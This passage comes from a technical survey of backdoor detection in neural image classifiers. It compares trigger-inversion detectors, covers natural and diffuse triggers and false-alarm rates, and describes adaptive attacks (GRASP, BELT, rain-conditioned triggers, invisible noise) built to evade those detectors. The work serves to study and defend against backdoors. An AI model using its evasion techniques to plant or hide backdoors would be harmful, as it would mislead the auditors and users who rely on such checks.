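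Substitute triggers are most misleading when an auditor treats them as a description of the attack. In one TrojAI model, Reese and colleagues found a small patch on the traffic sign that caused the same relabeling as the planted trigger, an Instagram-style filter. An auditor who found only the patch would warn people about stickers and miss the filtered photographs.

### Can people recognize the planted trigger?

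To learn what the attacker planted, someone has to look at the recovered image and identify what it shows. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a benchmark for this, with 12 backdoors of three types. It tests seven existing methods that synthesize images from a model, scored by how well those images help people identify the trigger. It also tests 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an existing image, which can reveal a trigger only if the defender already has a picture containing it. The synthesis methods did better without needing such a picture, but still had "much room for improvement."

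In a later competition on the same task, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked entrants for methods to help crowdworkers identify backdoors in image classifiers trained at ImageNet scale. The entries set a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but Casper and colleagues concluded that helping people reliably diagnose backdoors was still difficult. Both results are a few years old and concern convolutional networks, but they suggest that a patch that a person could not name can still reach a high attack success rate.

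### Triggers nobody planted

A clean model can also have an input change that reliably forces one output. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *EX-RAY* from a downloadable clean ImageNet classifier. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of a photograph makes the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. Parts of the patch resemble a junco's eyes and beak.

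Such natural triggers are unavoidable if the patch can be large enough. As Liu and colleagues point out, covering 80% of any photograph with a picture of a junco will probably make a model classify it as "junco." A detector therefore has to rely on natural triggers being larger than planted ones, and often they aren't. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the classes were blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

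Limiting the search to small patches doesn't solve the problem, because planted triggers can be large too. In TrojAI's second round, the planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Other natural triggers may look like noise to a person. One example is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a model misclassify many different images. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that these perturbations cause missed backdoors as well as false alarms. A search can settle on one for every class, so the target class no longer stands out. Contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP also have natural triggers, and in language models an ordinary jailbreak can raise a similar false alarm.

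A natural trigger can also be a physical object. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could hide a military base from this classifier by building a soccer field there.

### TrojAI's study of clean models

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. Such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, which covered text as well as images, and 3% or less in the other three.

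In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs to make a model more robust. This is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, TrojAI introduced adversarial training in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and the share of false alarms from ABS did fall. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether adversarial training caused the later mistakes, and many clean models with similar training were not misjudged.

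They also tested directly whether natural triggers are as strong as planted ones. In the last image classification round, they optimized patches on both clean and backdoored models. Some of these patches were small, covering 5% to 15% of the traffic sign, as the planted polygons did. Most of the small patches had similar success rates on both kinds of model. Only backdoored models had a group of patches with very high rates, and many of these were the backdoor. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class the attacker had targeted, 73% produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger.

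Excluding the rediscovered backdoors, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues therefore treat planted triggers as a different class of attack and conclude that natural ones did not distort the program's scores. That gap may not hold elsewhere, because TrojAI's evaluators designed their triggers to be nearly perfect, and an attacker could accept a lower success rate. The success rates of natural triggers also depend on the model and the size of the patch. Large patches often worked on clean TrojAI models, and the junco patch had a success rate of 78%.

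### Comparing features and calibrating the search

EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another detector works by adding the features that normally distinguish the target class from the original class. If a patch makes a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs by adding what looks like the number on a speed limit sign, it is probably natural. A yellow square with the same effect is more likely to be planted, because it doesn't look like any part of a speed limit sign.

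Let $g(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at a late layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. For a source class $V$ and a target class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the neurons such that swapping the masked activations between images of the two classes also swaps the predictions:

$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_V) + M\cdot g(x_T)\big) = T$$
$$h\big(M\cdot g(x_V) + (1-M)\cdot g(x_T)\big) = V$$

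This gives a mask $M_1$ for the normal difference between the classes. EX-RAY then repeats the search with images of class $V$ and the same images with the trigger added, which gives a mask $M_2$ for the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if

$$\text{sum}(\min(M_1, M_2)) > \beta \cdot \min(\text{sum}(M_1), \text{sum}(M_2))$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In an invented example with five neurons, let $M_1$ be (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.4, 0.6) has an overlap of 1.6 out of a possible 2, or 80%, and looks natural. One with the mask (1, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.3) has an overlap of only 15% and looks planted. Because the optimization is noisy, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job.

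Liu and colleagues tested this on the polygon backdoors from TrojAI's second round. They set a generous limit on patch size so that ABS would miss few of them. ABS alone caught 254 of 276 backdoored models but also flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19, but it also reduced the number of backdoored models caught to 198. Across all their TrojAI and ImageNet tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms and lost up to 30% of its correct detections.

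EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger resembles the normal difference between two classes. In one TrojAI model, the classes differed mainly in having red or white borders and the trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. It can also fail when two classes are so alike that almost any disturbance turns one into the other, because the disturbance needn't look like either class. An attacker can exploit the method by training the model so that images with the trigger have nearly the same activations as real images of the target class. When Liu and colleagues did this, ABS and EX-RAY together still detected the backdoored model, but at the attack's strongest workable setting they also flagged 65% of the clean models. The backdoored model's accuracy at that setting was 82%, down from 89% at the weakest setting.

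Another approach is to calibrate the search by running it on models known to be clean. A patch that works 88% of the time is weak evidence of a planted trigger if clean models of the same kind often have one as good. Even if the detector raises no false alarms, the defender must test it on at least 299 clean models to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. These models also have to resemble the suspect one in design and training data.

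Lukas and Kerschbaum get around the shortage by making a comparison model from the suspect model. They repair a copy and search for input changes that affect the original more than the copy. The two models should have much the same universal adversarial perturbations, so these cancel out in the comparison, while a planted trigger should work only on the original. The method needs some trusted images and depends on the repair having removed the trigger.

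### What an alarm is worth

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

The same calculation for Liu and colleagues' results on polygon triggers gives the following, again assuming that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor:

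| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| ABS | 92% | 39% | 2% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 72% | 3% | 17% |
| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 60% | 1% |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 50% | 13% | 4% |

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. At that rate, 90% of the example detector's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the rate among models that people download, but it may well be below 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would be right.

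If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor and a detector catches 90% of those, it can flag only about 0.9% of clean models if half its alarms are to be correct. Running a second detector on the flagged models would help, but less than if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. In TrojAI, detectors from different teams were sometimes wrong about the same clean models.

A negative result is more reliable than a positive one, at least for the kinds of backdoor the detector was tested on. Of the 8,920 models that the example detector labels clean, 10 have a backdoor, so a negative result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%.

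## Triggers spread across the whole image

Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm mostly look for patches, so a clean result from them is little evidence against a trigger that no patch can reproduce or that the search counts as large. Diffuse triggers, which change the whole image slightly instead of covering part of it, can have both properties.

### Kinds of diffuse trigger

The simplest kind is a blended pattern. The attacker chooses a picture $t$ and mixes it faintly into every image $x$:

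$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, each pixel's color is 90% from the original image and 10% from the trigger picture, such as a cartoon cat or random noise. A related attack, SIG, adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave.

Other attackers add noise too weak to see. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, add the same noise to every image and change each color value by at most 8 out of 255. They compute the noise by optimization, like a universal adversarial perturbation, and then train the model to respond to it, so the trigger is partly natural and partly planted. The optimized noise had an attack success rate of 98%, compared with 1% for random noise of the same strength.

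WaNet warps the image using a coarse grid of control points, for example 4 by 4. The attacker moves each point a little and shifts the pixels in between smoothly to match, which slightly bends straight edges. The change in each pixel depends on the picture, so the warp alters many pixels along the edge of a stop sign but barely changes a patch of plain sky. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for CLIP models, uses this warp as one of its test triggers.

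Style filters, such as those on Instagram, recolor each pixel according to its existing color. BppAttack rounds colors to fewer levels, for example 32 per channel instead of 256, and disguises the rounding by dithering. Frequency attacks rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture. *TCAP* (2026) describes one called FTrojan, which changes the strength of some medium and fine waves and then converts the result back into pixels. People are less sensitive to changes in those waves.

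Finally, the trigger can vary with the input. In the input-aware attack, a neural network generates a different pattern for each image.

Neural Cleanse's single mask and pattern can reproduce a blended picture exactly. They can approximate faint noise or a frequency trigger that adds the same waves to every image, but they can't reproduce a warp, color rounding or a pattern that varies with the input.

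### How a size penalty fails

In the invented ten-class example from earlier, the target's patch had a mask norm of 12 and an anomaly index of 10.6. Suppose the attacker had used a diffuse trigger instead, and the smallest change the search could find for the target had a norm of 85. Blending a picture into all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image at 8.3% strength would give that norm.

The median is still 98.5 and the median absolute deviation is still 5.5, so the index is 13.5 divided by 8.15, or about 1.7. This is below the threshold of 2, so the model passes. The target still has the smallest norm of the ten, but its norm would have to be below about 82 for the test to flag it.

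The penalty can also push the search away from the planted trigger. The norm approximates the number of changed pixels and does not depend on their colors, so the optimal solution gives extreme colors to the few pixels that affect the score most.

Suppose that fully replacing an ordinary pixel raises the target's score by 0.1, that each of 20 sensitive pixels raises it by 0.5, and that these effects add up. Blending a picture into the whole image at 8.3% raises the score by about 9.2, with a norm of 85. Replacing only the 20 sensitive pixels raises it by 10, with a norm of 20. The search will select those 20 pixels, even if they look nothing like the planted trigger.

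Clean classes can also have sensitive pixels, so a small scatter of extreme pixels may not distinguish the target class from them. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISTIL* that searches over pixels often produce this kind of adversarial noise.

Spreading a trigger across the image is not enough to defeat Neural Cleanse, however. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran several inversion methods five times on each of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, and checked whether each run identified the true target. Neural Cleanse was right every time for patches and blended patterns. It was right 16% of the time for warps, 18% for input-varying patterns and 16% for color rounding, compared with 10% for guessing.

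*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) states that a transparent trigger over the whole image "trivially" defeats many defenses, including Neural Cleanse. That seems too strong for blended patterns, because Neural Cleanse's search can represent them and may also find a smaller substitute.

Filter triggers are harder to detect than patches or warps. In tests reported in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), Neural Cleanse caught 19 of 20 models with patch backdoors, 8 of 20 with warps and 2 of 20 with a filter. Newer methods search for such triggers outside pixel space.

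### Searching in the model's features

A warp changes the pixels of a stop sign and a dog in very different ways, but a backdoored model has to react to both warped images in the same way. FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looks for this shared reaction. It assumes that a small group of features takes nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture.

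The method splits the model at its last convolutional layer into a part $A$, which turns images into features, and a part $B$, which turns features into class scores. It then trains an image-to-image network $F$ to act as the trigger, together with a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_{F,m}\; L\big(B((1-m)\cdot A(x) + m\cdot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \text{mean}\big(m\cdot A(F(x))\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the suspected target, and $t$ contains each masked feature's average value over the altered images. $F$ may change the images only slightly, as measured by mean squared difference. The masked features must vary little from one altered image to the next, and by default the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if inserting $t$ into the features of clean images produces the target more than 80% of the time.

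FeatureRE's reported 93% is its average detection accuracy across six tests. Four used CIFAR-10 models with patches, filters, warps or triggers that vary with the input, and two used warps on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Each test had 10 or 20 backdoored models and as many clean ones. FeatureRE detected 18 of the 20 models backdoored with filters, while K-Arm detected none. FeatureRE needs about ten clean images per class, and it assumes that the backdoor's features are few and separate from the ordinary ones.

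BTI-DBF, the method of Xu, Huang and colleagues, starts from the ordinary features, because the defender has clean images but no triggered ones. Its first step looks for a mask $m$ such that the model classifies clean images correctly using only the masked features, and incorrectly using only the rest:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(B(A(x)\cdot m),\, y\big) - L\big(B(A(x)\cdot(1-m)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

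The second step trains a generator $G$ that alters images so that the ordinary features stay as they were and the remaining ones change as much as possible:

$$\min_G \sum_x \Big[\lVert (A(x)-A(G(x)))\cdot m\rVert - \lVert (A(x)-A(G(x)))\cdot(1-m)\rVert\Big]$$

A limit on the distance between $x$ and $G(x)$ keeps the altered image close to the original. Neither formula contains a target class, so the defender doesn't need to search each class separately. The defender runs the altered images through the model and takes the class it predicts most often as the target. This took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

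BTI-DBF identified the correct target in 98% to 100% of runs for all six attacks in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Without its first step, this fell to between 22% and 68%. Every model in the comparison had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean one. The defender also had 5% of the training images, all clean.

*BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so it can fill up with ones and mark every feature as ordinary. Constraining the mask fixes this. BTI-DBF can also find the target without recovering the planted trigger. *REFINE* (2025) shows a case where BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but when the planted trigger was a blended pattern, it produced something quite different.

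### Searching in other image spaces

A trigger that changes every pixel may be small in another representation. FTrojan, for example, changes only some of the wave strengths, so a mask over those strengths could describe it compactly. UNICORN tries to learn a suitable representation during the search. If $\phi$ converts an image into the new representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the altered image is

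$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

where $m$ and $t$ are now a mask and pattern in that representation. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula Neural Cleanse uses. UNICORN uses two neural networks for $\phi$ and its inverse, and trains them together with the mask and pattern to make the model classify $\tilde{x}$ as the target.

Four constraints limit the search. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly reproduce it. The mask may cover about 10% of that representation. The altered image must have a structural similarity of at least 0.85 to the original, where 1 means identical. The features that the trigger activates must still produce the target when combined with the remaining features of a different image.

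Without this last constraint, the average attack success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one network design. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain that an unconstrained search finds general transformations unrelated to the backdoor. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised detection accuracy on filter backdoors only from 52.5% to 55%, so the new search space is also necessary.

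The triggers UNICORN recovered had a reported average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks and nine network designs on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy at classifying models as clean or backdoored was tested separately on CIFAR-10, and was 95% for patches, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for warps. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. It still assumes that the trigger is compact in some representation its networks can learn, and that clean models have no equally effective transformation.

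DISTIL restricts the search to pictures that an image generator can produce. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture appears. At each step, DISTIL nudges the unfinished picture $x_t$ in the direction

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x_t)}$$

where $f$ is the suspect classifier's probability for a class. The picture gradually becomes something the classifier assigns to the target and not to the source class. DISTIL also adds random noise to the classifier's input at every step, because adversarial patterns tend to stop working when slightly disturbed.

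The finished picture $\delta$ is the candidate trigger. DISTIL adds it to new images of the source class and measures how much more probability the classifier then gives the target than the source:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}\big[f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x+\delta) - f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

The model's overall score is the highest for any pair of classes. Making the trigger requires no clean images, but scoring it does.

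Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, using 11 attacks on each of three datasets and 100 clean models. Its average accuracy was 88.5%, 7.1 points higher than that of the runner-up, BTI-DBF. When they searched directly over pixels instead of using the diffusion model, accuracy fell in every TrojAI round they tried, in one round from 80% to 57%.

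DISTIL assumes that a backdoored model will react more strongly than a clean one to some fixed picture that the diffusion model can generate. No fixed picture can reproduce a warp, so when DISTIL detects a warp backdoor, it must be using a substitute trigger.

### Comparisons on the same attacks

The broadest comparison also comes from Mirzaei and colleagues, who ran 12 detectors on the same models. These are the accuracies, in percent, of five of them on CIFAR-10:

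| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 76 | 76 | 83 | 84 | 95 |
| Blended pattern | 65 | 74 | 78 | 86 | 93 |
| Sine-wave stripes | 52 | 64 | 66 | 82 | 93 |
| Warp | 64 | 56 | 65 | 87 | 84 |
| Color rounding | 63 | 55 | 75 | 76 | 89 |
| Input-varying pattern | 58 | 58 | 73 | 79 | 93 |

BTI-DBF was slightly better than DISTIL on warps, both here and on German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse had a perfect record in the earlier comparison but did worse here on blended patterns. In the earlier comparison, it only had to identify the target of a model known to have a backdoor, whereas here it had to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

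Methods tend to do best in their own developers' tests. UNICORN's accuracy on warps was 92.5% in one set of tests and 65% in this one. FeatureRE, which this comparison left out, correctly classified 93% of the models in its developers' CIFAR-10 warp test. When Xu, Huang and colleagues ran it on warps, it identified the target only 18% of the time. UNICORN identified the target 86% of the time on those models, but only 18% on input-varying patterns and 34% on color rounding. BTI-DBF identified the target for every warp backdoor in its developers' CIFAR-10 test, but for only 65% of those in the DISTIL tests on traffic signs. The tasks and datasets differ, but gaps this large suggest that the methods are sensitive to their settings and to how the attacker trained the model.

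All five inversion methods that Xu, Koffas and colleagues tried did badly against their invisible noise trigger. They trained 20 models at each of three poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF never detected more than 5 of the 20, and FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none. The training also spread the backdoor over many neurons, so the noise may not be the only reason the methods did badly.

Even simple triggers could be harder to find in larger networks. The FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF papers relied heavily on ResNet-18, which has 18 layers. Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed a white-square trigger covering 3.5% of the image in all three of their CIFAR-10 networks with more than 100 layers, but found it in a 19-layer network.

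### The cost of a wider search

Allowing more kinds of change never increases the size of the smallest change that works, as long as size is measured the same way. This applies to clean classes as well as the target, so detection improves only if the target's norm falls more than the others.

In the ten-class example, suppose a wider search lowers the target's norm from 85 to 30. If each clean class's norm falls by 10, the target's anomaly index rises from 1.7 to 7.2, and the defender detects the backdoor. If each clean class's norm falls by 60, the index drops to 1.0.

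Some of the changes that a wider search finds will be natural triggers. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao et al., 2022) traces these to biases in the training data. If most of the ships in a dataset were photographed in bluish light, for example, a blue filter might make a clean model classify other images as ships. A search for small patches would miss this, but a search that includes filters could report it as a backdoor.

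Wang, Mei and colleagues measured this trade-off for FeatureRE by varying how much the search could change the image, using 20 models with input-varying triggers and 20 clean ones. With the strictest limit, the search caught 18 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. With the default, it caught 19 and flagged 1, and with the loosest, it caught all 20 but flagged 3. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, moving from the default to the loosest limit would reduce the share of alarms that were correct from about 16% to 6%, though 20 clean models are too few to estimate these rates well.

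A larger search space can also make the recovered trigger less like the planted one. In UNICORN's tests on warps, the similarity between the internal features that the two triggers produced was 0.54 out of a maximum of 1 when the mask could cover 1% of the learned representation, 0.80 at 10% and 0.65 at 20%.

The evidence on UNICORN's false alarms conflicts. Its developers found one false alarm among 20 clean models, and Reese and colleagues call UNICORN "a robust solution." But Xu, Koffas and colleagues report that it tends to flag every class as a target, even in clean models. This conflict matters because UNICORN flags a model whenever the trigger recovered for any class works more than 90% of the time, and unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't require one class to stand out from the rest.

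A narrow search can be better when the defender knows what kind of trigger to expect. In two early TrojAI rounds, which Mirzaei and colleagues say used mainly patch-like triggers, K-Arm's accuracy was at least 90% and DISTIL's was 83%. In the last image classification round they tested, DISTIL's accuracy was 80% and K-Arm's was 62%. A defender could run both, but any model flagged by either would need further checks, because using both would produce more false alarms than using one.

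## Attackers who plan for inversion, and the limits of any search

In most of the tests so far, the attackers did nothing to hide their triggers from an optimizer. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs the backdoor to survive it. The trigger can then be hard for gradient descent to find even if it is small and of a kind that the search covers. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, though an attack called Poison-then-Hide takes the same approach to contrastive image-text models.

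### Why ordinary triggers are easy to find

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) report in *Gradient Shaping* that trigger inversion won 9 of 11 TrojAI rounds. They asked whether this was because the method was strong or the attacks were weak, and concluded that the attacks had made the search easy.

A yellow square is a much simpler feature than the shape and lettering of a stop sign, so a network learns it easily and still responds to it when noise distorts it. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors often tolerate more noise than the model's ordinary task does. Training therefore leaves a wide region of similar patterns around the planted trigger that also produce the target. Once a search reaches the edge of this region, the gradient leads it to a working trigger.

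Zhu and colleagues measure the basin by taking an image with the trigger and finding the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the model from predicting the target. The average over many images is the trigger effective radius. They compared this radius with Neural Cleanse's AUC for ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, using ten clean and ten backdoored models for each kind. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC ($r^2 = 0.60$). This correlation doesn't prove that the radius is the cause, because the ten kinds also differ in other ways, such as whether they use patches or warps. A more controlled test kept the attack the same and varied only the setting that controls the radius, and Neural Cleanse did better as the radius grew.

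A narrower basin is harder to find. If the loss were flat everywhere outside the basin, a search would succeed only if it started inside. A 90% chance of success would then take 22 random starts for a basin that fills 10% of the search space, and 2,302 for one that fills 0.1%. Width matters even more when the trigger has many pixels. A nine-pixel patch has 27 color values, and halving the basin's width in all 27 directions shrinks its volume by a factor of about 134 million. Real losses slope outside the basin, so a real search does much better than this. But the optimizer can still step over a narrow basin unless its steps are very small.

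Zhu and colleagues prove versions of this argument for two simplified kinds of function. The first is one-dimensional and made of straight pieces. The second can have many dimensions but satisfies a condition that rules out false minima where gradient descent could get stuck. A real trigger search has many false minima, so the proofs support the explanation but don't establish it for real networks.

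### Narrowing the basin

Zhu and colleagues designed GRASP, an attack that shrinks the radius while barely affecting the attack's success rate. It works with many kinds of trigger, and the attacker only needs to contribute some of the training data. They report that it defeated Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and two other inversion methods. In a test with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's AUC stayed low across the settings they tried. They also found that GRASP did not make backdoors easier to detect by weight analysis.

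A narrow basin has drawbacks for the attacker. If the trigger tolerates less noise than the ordinary task does, adding noise to the training data can disable the backdoor without much harm to the model. A trigger that must match closely is also harder to use in the physical world, though this doesn't affect an attacker who can edit the image file directly. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note worked on a real stop sign because the network responded to a square photographed in ordinary light with an ordinary camera.

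Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, start from the fact that many defenses never find the planted trigger and rely on near-copies that also work. Their attack makes near-copies fail. They measure its effect with a score called exclusivity:

$$\text{exclusivity} = 1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \delta_{\max} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_b \rVert}\right)^{R\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that leaves it working, $\delta_b$ is the largest change that the allowed pixel values permit, $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger and $R$ is the range of their values. A score of 0% means that the trigger still works after the largest possible change, and 100% means that only the exact trigger works.

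On CIFAR-10, BELT raised the exclusivity of a 6-by-6-pixel patch from 0% to 85–87%. The attack success rate stayed at about 100%, and accuracy on clean images was about the same as a clean model's. For a blended picture, exclusivity rose only from 1% to 16–20%. Qiu and colleagues report that the strengthened patch backdoor evaded most of the defenses they tested, including ABS.

The exclusivity score makes the trigger seem more exact than it is. With 36 pixels and values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 6, so a score of 85% means that $\delta_{\max}$ is still 73% as large as the largest possible change. Some heavily altered versions of the trigger must therefore still work. The score also depends on a gradient search for $\delta_{\max}$, and it will be too high if that search stalls too early. It covers only altered versions of the planted trigger, so it doesn't show whether a completely different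 pattern, such as a blue triangle in place of the yellow square, would also activate the backdoor.

### Triggers that work on only some images

A source-specific trigger, like the one in the original stop sign attack, works only on images from certain classes, so a defender can still find it by searching each pair of classes separately.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trigger that works only under a condition unrelated to the class. In one example, a white square changes the label of any traffic sign, but only if the photograph shows rain. In another, an object detector misses a person wearing a certain blue T-shirt, again only in rain.

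Suppose a tenth of the defender's photographs show rain. The planted square then produces the target class on only about a tenth of the images. To reach Neural Cleanse's 99% threshold, the search must find a patch that also works on the dry-weather images, where the backdoored model behaves like a clean one. The target class's patch is therefore about as large as the patches for the other classes.

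Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 20 such models. Some classified traffic signs, with rain as the condition, and the others classified faces, with eyeglasses as the condition. Neural Cleanse scanned each model 20 times and missed the backdoor every time, even though the trigger was a plain white square in a fixed position. Its average anomaly indexes were between 1.55 and 1.72. ABS also failed. MM-BD, a detector that doesn't reconstruct triggers, missed three of ten traffic sign models. Ma and colleagues then trained ten more models with an attack success rate of only about 90%, and MM-BD missed all ten.

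Sun and colleagues appear to contradict this, but the two groups probably tested different backdoors. When Sun and colleagues tested the same attack on another set of faces, Neural Cleanse identified 72% of the targeted classes. Their trigger, as they describe it, was the smile itself, with no separate square.

A defender could search the rainy photographs separately, but there is no list of possible conditions as there is of classes. With ten yes-or-no features and 43 possible targets, single features would require 860 searches, and pairs of features another 7,740. If none of the defender's photographs show rain, the planted square won't work on any of them.

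### What makes a backdoor detectable in principle

TrojAI's Indiana team tried to identify the properties that make any backdoor detectable, whatever the method. As Reese and colleagues explain, the team compared two probability distributions over inputs and outputs. One describes the ordinary task, and the other describes the task that the backdoored model has in effect learned. The distance $d$ between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If it is close to zero, a detector has little to work with. The team proved that

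$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

$\Pr(B)$ is the probability that the trigger would work on an ordinary input. It grows with the trigger's robustness, because a backdoor that accepts slight variations works on more inputs. $\beta$ measures how much extra weight the backdoored model gives to inputs with the trigger. In practice it also grows with side effects, which are disagreements between the backdoored model and a clean one on inputs without the trigger. $\Delta$ measures how much the outputs change when the trigger is present. $\kappa$ measures how much rarer inputs become once they carry the trigger, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result holds when $\kappa\beta$ is at least 1, meaning the trigger is more common in the backdoor's distribution than in ordinary data.

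Suppose 30% of inputs are stop signs, the trigger works on all of them and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the trigger is very rare in ordinary data, $Z$ is about 1.03 and the distance is at most 0.029. If the trigger works only in rain and a tenth of the photographs show rain, $\Pr(B)$ falls to 3% and the upper bound on the distance falls to 0.003. GRASP and BELT also reduce $\Pr(B)$ by making the trigger less robust.

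Making the output change milder helps the attacker less. The two limits differ by $(1-\Delta)\Pr(B)/\kappa$, where $\Pr(B)/\kappa$ is the probability that an input from ordinary data contains the trigger. For a yellow square on a stop sign, that probability is tiny, so $\Delta$ hardly matters, but it could matter for a trigger that is common in ordinary photographs.

A defender can't calculate the distance for a suspect model, because most of the terms depend on the unknown trigger. The formula also doesn't predict how long a search would take. Search time can differ greatly even between equally effective backdoors, as in Hwang and Seok's FAST and SLOW families.

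### Searches designed for evasive triggers

Isolate Trigger, the method of Sun and colleagues, pushes each image away from its own class and records which class it ends up in, rather than pushing images toward each class in turn. If images move to one class unusually quickly and often, that class is suspect. A second stage compares the suspect model with a reference model that the defender has trained on clean data, and uses the differences to limit where on the image the trigger can appear.

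These are the shares of targeted classes that the two methods identified:

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, traffic signs | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Full-image waves, handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Full-image waves, traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Colored square over a face | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Smile, faces | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The improvement is largest for wave triggers. The triggers Neural Cleanse recovered from those models had attack success rates of 30% on digits and 8% on traffic signs, compared with 99% and 82% for Isolate Trigger. Isolate Trigger's first stage is also fast, because it doesn't search class by class. On traffic signs it took 0.27 seconds per image, compared with 75 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second stage took 22 seconds on traffic signs. On faces it took 541 seconds, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse.

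The comparison used three fairly small datasets and left out GRASP and BELT. All the attacks tested are older than Isolate Trigger, so none was an adaptive attack on it. The figures count classes, so they don't show how often the method would reject a clean model. The method also needs a reference model, and a user with enough data to train a good one may not need the supplier's model.

In *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model's owner, rather than an attacker, plants the backdoor as a lock, and the person searching for the trigger is a thief who has copied the model. The owner derives the trigger from a fingerprint of their hardware. The model classifies 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the trigger, but only 6.0% without it.

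Neural Cleanse gave this model an anomaly index of 1.3, well below its threshold of 2, and its best patch restored accuracy to only 31%. It was looking for a change that sends every image to one class, but this trigger sends each image to its correct class. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the same mask and pattern but replaced the single target with each image's correct label $y_k$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(A(x_k, m, \Delta)), y_k\big) + \lambda \, \lVert m \rVert_1$$

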